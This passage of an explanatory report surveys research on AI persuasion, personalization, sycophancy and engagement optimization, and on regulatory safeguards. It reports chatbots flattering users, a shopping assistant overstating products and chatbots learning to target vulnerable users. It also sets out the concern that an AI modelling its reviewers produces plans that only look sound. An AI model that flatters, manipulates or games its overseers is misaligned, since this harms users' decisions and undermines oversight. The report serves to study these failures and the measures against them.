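| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On China and NATO, the untailored message did significantly better than the tailored one. The average difference across the four issues could be due to chance. Each extra trait added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

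Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may represent different groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or reinforcement learning from human feedback may have pushed it toward each group's most common opinion, so that it writes for a stereotype in which few members of the group recognize themselves. If so, training on pooled approval made the model worse at personalization.

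Other experiments had similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. A study of climate messages, described in LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025), found that even finer targeting was not uniquely powerful.

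### Experiments that favor personal data

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report clearer gains from personalization in seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts, and 120 people rated which ad in each pair was more effective. Extraverts tended to favor the ad written for extraverts, with a standardized effect of 0.40. The effects were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while the effect for agreeableness was not significant. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

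In these two experiments, people preferred an ad written for their own type to one written for the opposite type. This doesn't show that a matched ad would work better than a good ad written for everyone, or that it would change anyone's mind.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) matched political ads to people's personalities and found small but consistent effects. It estimated that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch. But this estimate is based on how persuasive people rated the ads. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that matched ads kept an advantage even when people were warned.

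The most widely cited evidence that personalization aids persuasion comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view when they debated GPT-4 equipped with these facts than when they debated a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could be due to chance. The facts did not detectably help human opponents.

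Because of a calculation error, the original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, still estimate that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal facts beat human debaters, but it was too small to show how much the facts contributed.

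### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that measured how much personal data adds to persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of using personal data. They put people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with personal facts, and used those facts to help select replies.

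They also tested what a model could learn from other people's conversations by training it on 56,283 of them to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, which is best-of-n sampling with predicted opinion change in place of approval.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
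|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Selecting replies with the pooled predictor, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies with the pooled predictor, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

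On open models, pooled experience increased persuasion more than five times as much as personal data did. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only slightly more from pooled experience than from personal data, perhaps because their replies varied less, so the predictor had less to choose from.

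The most effective tactic was the same for everyone. Models packed the conversation with claims that sounded relevant, and accuracy suffered. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The pooled predictor reduced accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

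Even without personal data, the models could read everything the participant typed, which may reveal much of the same information as a profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what researchers compare a tailored message with. It looks effective compared with a message meant for somebody else, but much less so compared with a strong generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), wrongly personalized appeals for donations consistently did worst, behind even generic ones. Correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two experiments. In that experiment, the human writers wrote for people in their own demographic group, while in the other they had to write for several groups.

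The accuracy of the guess may also explain why Tappin's team found a benefit and Hackenburg and Margetts did not. Tappin's model had learned from thousands of people which ad worked on which group, while GPT-4 had to guess what a given group would find convincing.

Researchers also measure different outcomes, which don't always change together. Matz and Simchon relied heavily on people's opinions of the messages, while Hackenburg measured changes in their opinions of the issues. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

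The type of personal data may matter too. In a letter about the GPT-4 experiment, Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographic facts were unlikely to help and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) replied that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain these facts. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that richer data might produce an effect they had missed.

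In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyzed data from a microtargeting experiment. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found ads in general. The ads differed less from one another, and personalizing an ad made the smallest difference. This suggests that everyone could be partly right, because personalization can have a real effect and still matter less than writing a better ad.

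How hard the system tries to persuade people can also matter a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored book when a chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with about 27% when it included sponsored books in its results without promoting them. This difference is far larger than the effect of adding personal data in any of the political experiments, although people probably change their choice of book more easily than a political opinion.

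The evidence on personalization by AI is limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly tested personalization. For now, the best estimate is that personal data add a little to a good general message, and may add more when the system has learned from results which messages suit which people.

### Twenty ratings or a million

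Statistics help explain why average tendencies are so useful. Suppose a company wants to know how often one user prefers a flattering answer to a plain one. If she has rated n pairs of answers and chose flattery in a share p of them, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a user chose flattery in 10 of 20 ratings, the margin of error would be 22 percentage points, so her true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With a million ratings pooled from a random sample of users, and a share also near 50%, the margin on the average user's share would be 0.1 points. One person would have to rate about 9,600 pairs to reduce her own margin to one point.

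The company can improve its guess about her by combining her own ratings with the population average. Suppose users choose flattery in 60% of ratings on average, and their true shares typically differ from that average by 10 points (one standard deviation). If she chose flattery in eight of her 20 ratings, or 40%, the best estimate of her true share is about 51%, because the population average gets slightly more than half the weight. If users typically differ by only 3 points, her own ratings get 7% of the weight, and the estimate is 59%.

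Even perfect knowledge of each user may add little. Suppose a company that flatters everyone gives people the answer they prefer 60% of the time. If it knew exactly how often each user prefers flattery, it could give each one the answer they choose more often. Its success rate would rise only to about 62% if users' rates typically differ by 10 points, but to about 78% if they differ by 30. Personal data therefore help most where tastes vary widely, as in music, and least where people share the same weakness.

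Even a million ratings can be misleading if the people who give them differ from those who don't, and collecting more from the same kinds of people won't correct that.

### What a stateless system still knows

A stateless system loses the 20 ratings when the session ends. It keeps what it learned from the million, because training has already stored that in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. Deleting the conversation logs afterwards doesn't change the weights. If the company retrains the model on recent conversations, the model learns more of the same kind of thing, even though the chatbot never remembers any individual user.

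A stateless model can also learn a lot about someone within a single conversation. Salvi and colleagues cite research showing that AI can infer personal attributes from people's messages and social media posts. People who want advice often disclose such details themselves, describing their job, their marriage and their fears.

Pooled data make such clues more informative. Suppose 2% of users are unusually easy to influence, and half of them use a certain kind of phrase in their first message, while only 1% of other users do. A user who writes the phrase then has about a 50% chance of being in the susceptible group, up from 2%. The model learned from earlier users what the phrase implies, and this user supplies it again in every session. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to target vulnerable users in this way.

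If the session is wiped, the model can't learn over several weeks which approach works on a particular person, or bring up a worry she mentioned in March. But the experiments so far support the prediction that influence needs no stored profile. Hackenburg's models and the generic messages both shifted people's opinions without one.

### When personal history helps

The strongest recent evidence for the value of individual data comes from games. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) had 8,167 Xbox users play through AI-written stories that paused to let the player choose what happened next, usually from four options. The players made 44,226 choices. The researchers trained several methods on the first 80% of each player's choices and tested them on the rest.

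| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Model of personal history | 37.7% |
| Always picking the most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 without the history | 30.9% |
| Guessing at random | 25.4% |

The model of personal history beat GPT-5 using matrix factorization, a simple method that describes each player and each option with a few numbers learned from everyone's past choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on population-level objectives leaves language models poor at recognizing what a particular person enjoys.

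That may be true, but the comparison is a weak test of it because the two methods that beat GPT-5 had both learned from how other players voted at the same points in the same stories, and GPT-5 had not. Personal history did help GPT-5, by 3.3 points.

The advantage of personal history over popularity was only 1.3 points, and the plausible ranges for the two methods overlap. The advantage came entirely from people who had played a single game. Among those who had played two or more, popularity did slightly better (37.8% compared with 36.8%), though a longer history should have made them easier to predict. Knowledge of a player also transferred poorly between games. The personal model was right 39% of the time when it had data on the player from earlier in the same game, and 29% when its data came only from other games. The participants were all English-speaking gamers, so the two methods may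 compare differently in other groups.

### Should AI avoid modeling people?

If general knowledge of people is enough to influence them, deleting personal records won't prevent manipulation. A more radical approach is to build AI that knows as little as possible about people in general. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to take this option seriously. They were writing about future systems with very general abilities. They used "human models" to mean anything a system learns about how people think or what they want, including predictions of what people will approve of.

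Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system knows about the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and experts review the plan. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about experts, a plan that looks good probably is good, but if it has also learned what experts approve of, the plan may only look good. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests, which makes the score a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

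Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one plan in ten is sound, and experts approve 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. Half of the approved plans are then sound. If the AI learns to write unsound plans that experts approve 60% of the time, only one approved plan in seven is sound, even though the experts are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a fairly small design error could lead an AI that understands human psychology to manipulate people, whereas one that understands only chemistry would have to learn about people first. They admit that avoiding human models is hard, because most useful tasks involve people in some way and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of the person who designed it.

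*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah's main objection to building AI that doesn't model people is that they could no longer supervise how it reasons, because their corrections would teach it about them. He thinks such supervision could make AI much safer. A system judged only by its results may achieve those results in ways nobody would accept. If it became capable enough, it might also start studying people on its own because that served its goals.

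How much an AI learns about people from supervision depends on its task. Shah guessed that correcting an AI's reasoning might multiply what a physics system knows about people by ten, but add only about 1% in sales or marketing, where the task itself is about people. He said he had made up these numbers. He had first claimed that the task mattered and the source of feedback did not, but changed his mind when Garrabrant pointed out that supervision carries information about humans even when the task is physics. Shah still expects good supervision to prevent manipulation, while Garrabrant is more doubtful that anyone could tell a system that understands people from one that is manipulating them.

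The history of engagement optimization supports the worry about approval, since headlines, feeds and GPT-4o all won tests in ways that did not serve users. But it also shows that removing human models isn't enough, because a bandit algorithm with no model of a reader can still select a misleading headline. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated a version of this problem, in which people who keep rejecting bad designs and trying again may eventually select one that fools them. They considered this pressure weaker than training directly on approval, which is plausible for a few rounds of testing but less reassuring at a company that runs 100,000 experiments a year.

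The precedents also give Shah's side some support. People who examined the systems' behavior spotted GPT-4o's flattery and the harm from Facebook's 2018 ranking, both of which the companies' main metrics had missed. Shah's guess about marketing probably also applies to chatbots that give personal advice. These chatbots learn about people from their training text and from every conversation, so withholding human supervision would hide very little from them.

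## Which safeguards have been tried?

A system can exploit people's average tendencies without any personal data, so a safeguard has to act on the optimization itself. A company can change what it optimizes or limit how strongly it optimizes, and a government can require it to show outsiders the results. Social platforms have tried these measures for longer than chatbot developers have, so most of the evidence of their effects comes from social media feeds.

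### Asking people what a post was worth

The most direct replacement for counting clicks is to ask users about the posts they see. A platform asks a small random sample of users, for example, whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and adds the prediction to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

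These safeguards have had modest but real effects. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It later tried predicting which posts users would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the small X that hides a post. This raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and made inflammatory viral content 8 to 10% less common.

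Surveys are less useful when a platform predicts people's answers poorly. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If a feed kept only the 10% of posts with the highest predicted ratings, and the predictions were perfect, people's actual ratings of those posts would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, they would average only about 0.35 standard deviations above it.

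Whoever writes a survey question partly chooses what the feed promotes, because "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can experiment with wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question picked for that reason may still improve the feed, but the answers are not independent evidence of what users want.

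Surveys are a less promising remedy for chatbots, because developers already train on ratings. People surveyed right after a conversation would probably also favor responses that agree with them, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Waiting for the delayed cost

Platforms also give each post a quality score that is the same for every viewer, and demote posts that resemble clickbait or spam. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early results of doing this were the opposite of the later ones.

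| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality scores from some users' ranking | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |

In both cases, higher quality would have looked like a loss in an ordinary launch test of a week or two. Facebook's analysts have described the same pattern with notifications. Sending fewer reduced visits at first, but over about a year people came to use the app more.

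Google developed a way to measure such delayed effects in search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore ads. A new layout changes both the page and, gradually, how people respond to it. To separate these effects, the experimenters showed one group the new layout for a long period and then showed everybody the same page. Any remaining difference between the groups was due to a change in the users.

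Suppose a results page has two ads and each gets 5 clicks per 100 searches, for a total of 10. A third ad of the same kind raises the total to 15. But if the extra ads are poor and people later become 40% less likely to click on any ad, the total falls to 9. A test that stopped in the first week would have shown a gain of 50%, but the lasting result is a loss of 10%. If both groups are then shown two ads, the control group clicks 10 times per 100 searches and the group that had seen three clicks 6 times.

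Google's research paper *Focus on the Long-Term* found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove ads blindness, the tendency to ignore ads. Google used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, and its studies of ads blindness led it to halve the ad load on mobile searches. This is the best evidence that a company will give up immediate revenue once it can see the delayed cost, though Google had an added incentive because the cost fell on Google itself.

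A chatbot company could use the same design by giving some users a more candid version for three months, returning everyone to the same version, and testing whether the first group had become better at accepting criticism or checking answers.

Long experiments don't by themselves change what a platform optimizes for. Cunningham and colleagues mostly judge quality signals by retention (whether people keep using the platform), but people may keep using something they would rather use less. Measures closer to users' interests are hard to move. Changes to ranking usually shift well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and when Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 ranking change, it found no difference in general well-being. Narrower goals work better. For example, one platform found it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly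 raise their general well-being.

Some safeguards also cause a lasting drop in the time users spend on a platform. In the 2020 election experiments, the chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A company that was the only one to make this change would expect competitors to gain much of that time, as other apps did when people deactivated their accounts.

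### Rewarding something other than approval

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent of a long experiment is hindsight feedback, in which a rater judges the advice after seeing its results instead of at the end of the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a simulated shopping assistant. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but made their purchases worse, because the assistant learned to give an overly positive impression of products that lacked a feature the customer needed. Training produced more useful advice when raters saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before rating it.

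The method depends on the simulation, and it is much harder to simulate whether someone should leave her husband than whether a television has the right resolution, which is easy. Real outcomes would be better evidence, but they arrive months later and have many causes. Sharma and colleagues found that people who have adopted a false belief tend to keep approving of the conversation that encouraged it, so hindsight helps only if the person has discovered the mistake.

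Developers can also have an AI model grade responses against written principles. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. According to the company, the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce a fault once it measures it, though some users disliked the result.

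A sycophancy score carries the usual risk of proxy metrics. A grader may penalize "What a brilliant question!" but miss an answer that politely leaves out the strongest objection to the user's plan. If the developer trains against the grader for long enough, the obvious flattery will disappear first, and the score will improve faster than the advice. A second test not used in training can detect this, much as Jiang and colleagues used a second preference model to decide when to stop training AdLlama.

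Filters for surface features have worked less well. Deleting emojis before scoring did not stop Meta's characters from using more of them, and correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. Limits on optimization, such as Meta's cap on win rates, are easy to impose, but the right level is hard to choose, and they only slow the model's progress toward the wrong target.

### Who can stop a launch?

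After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, its first list of remedies included letting more users try new versions and give feedback before release. More user feedback would not have helped much, because users in the A/B test had liked the update and only the company's own testers had objected.

OpenAI's later changes addressed the problem more directly. The company promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that behavioral issues "should be launch blocking". OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment.

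Such tests have to cover the product as people will use it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on the model's behavior. A test of the model without that message could have missed those effects.

A veto makes sense when an A/B test can't detect the harm, but it is subjective, and a cautious reviewer could hold up a useful model because its tone seems odd. The larger weakness is that the company decides how much weight to give the objection, and it may put engagement first, as Facebook did with fixes to its 2018 ranking.

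Competitors can act as an outside check. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models, and Anthropic reported some degree of sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3.

Companies have also begun to publish measurements from ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude spoke frankly, gave praise in proportion to merit, and held its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The higher rates are unsurprising because nobody can check the answers on these subjects.

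These figures can't be compared with the rates that Cheng and colleagues reported. Those rates come from disputes in which readers had judged the user to be wrong, while many people who ask Claude for guidance may be right. Anthropic also built the classifier, ran it and chose what to publish.

### Banning manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

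The wording suits population-level manipulation in two ways. It covers distorting the behavior of "a group of persons" as well as of one person, so a regulator need not show that the system had a profile of anyone. It also covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behavior. The European Commission's guidelines accept that a system can learn such techniques in training, including from human feedback, without anyone intending it.

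The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. A chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking essential medication could well meet it, but one that leaves millions of people slightly less willing to apologize probably would not, unless a court were willing to add up small harms across a population. A regulator would also need a comparison group to show that the technique changed people's decisions, and usually only the company has one.

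In the United States, the proposed DETOUR Act would come closer to regulating A/B testing. Senators introduced it in 2019, but Congress has not passed it. It would bar large platforms from designing interfaces that impair users' choices, and would require informed consent and independent review for behavioral experiments on users. Requiring consent would address the complaint that users were not asked before being tested on, but it would not protect those who later get the version the platform adopts.

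States have moved faster on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 with similar duties, including a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. Legislators removed the original California bill's only provision aimed at engagement itself, which would have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use.

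The remaining safeguards may help in a crisis, but reminding people that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to weaken the effect of flattery. In research by Cheng and colleagues, flattery worked just as well on people who believed it came from an AI.

Congress may override state laws of this kind. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a House bill that would override state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI. They preferred a Senate version that leaves the states their powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act*, 2026).

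### Addictive design in Europe

European regulators have mostly used another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach, objecting that infinite scroll and a steady supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The fine could reach 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

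The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram in July, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $12 billion.

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about the risk of drawing users, especially young people and vulnerable adults, into a run of videos that harm their mental health. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the case but argues that lasting reform needs binding rules.

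The European Commission has proposed such rules in its own KIDS Act, unrelated to the American bill, and in a Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

The case about TikTok's ranking comes closest to changing what a company optimizes. A ban on infinite scroll removes one way to raise engagement, but a company that keeps the same metric and testing program will look for others. The ban also takes away a feature many people find convenient.

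### Juries, settlements and free speech

In the United States, the main pressure has come from lawsuits. On March 25, 2026, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) collects campaigners' reactions. The judge declined to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

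In August, Meta agreed to a far larger settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion, with Minnesota and a coalition of 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), Meta must also add safety features for children on Facebook and Instagram.

US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have argued that the product's design, not users' posts, caused the harm. A Minnesota judge accepted this distinction in the state's suit against TikTok. The judge wrote that the case concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", as quoted by the attorney general's office in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026).

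Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision and that calling it a design defect leaves little of the legal protection. It also argues that the science of social media addiction doesn't support the verdicts.

The experiments on feeds partly support this second objection, since they found small average effects on mood. But an average can't show whether a product harmed a particular person. A jury can consider that person's history, which the average leaves out, but it has no comparison group to show how she would have fared without the app.

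Courts have ruled differently on laws that target addictive features. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block parts of California's law on social media addiction, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). That December, another federal court blocked an Arkansas law banning features that platforms know to be harmful, because the judge thought the law would likely restrict a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

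Minnesota has passed a more specific ban. From July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* will forbid infinite scroll, autoplay, most push notifications, like counts and rewards for heavy use on the accounts of children under 16. It will also ban feeds that use a child's personal information to choose posts, except posts from accounts the child follows. Because the law restricts only personalized selection, a feed that showed every child the same posts, picked because they had held the attention of millions of others, would apparently remain legal if it were divided into pages.

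NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, calls this sort of regulation paternalistic. It argues that people can change their own settings and that the state should not assume they choose badly. But many people keep the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two defaults for a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the counts were visible by default, 0.72% of people hid them, and when they were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The company's default therefore decided the outcome for about a third of users, so leaving the matter to users would not have removed paternalism.

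### Making companies publish their experiments

Another Minnesota law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires platforms to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must give the results for each version, including how the change affected people's viewing of posts they consider high or low quality, posts that match or contradict their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. They must also explain how their ranking weighs quality and stated preferences against other signals.

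The threshold is low enough that a company could stay below 1,000 users only by running tests too small to be of much use. With 500 people in each of two arms and a click-through rate of 1.5%, a test can reliably detect only a difference of about 2.2 percentage points or more, which is larger than the rate itself.

If such a law had been in force in 2018, Facebook might have had to publish the results of its tests of the new ranking. The public instead learned of them three years later from leaked documents. But the law doesn't require companies to report effects on mood, sleep or beliefs, and they can't report effects they haven't measured. It may also discourage them from asking users whether they consider a post high quality.

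The requirement took effect on July 1, 2025, the day after NetChoice sued to stop it. NetChoice (2025), the group's summary of the case, argues that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation, and pressures platforms to promote what the state prefers. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025), a NetChoice lawyer said that publishing algorithms could also help bad actors. Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that companies had tested powerful and addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret".

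Disclosure risks helping bad actors, since publishers and political parties learned to exploit Facebook's ranking even without seeing the formula. The trade-secret argument looks weaker now that X has published its weights, but X did so voluntarily, which doesn't test a company's legal right to keep them secret. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists no ruling in its coverage up to April 2026. Minnesota's legislature kept the disclosure rule when it amended the law in 2026. In April 2026, NetChoice also sued over the state's requirement for mental health warnings on social media.

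The rule applies to social media platforms, which Minnesota's newer law defines as services where people mainly post things for one another. A chatbot that talks to each user one-on-one probably wouldn't meet that definition, so a company could test a more flattering version on a million people without having to publish the result.
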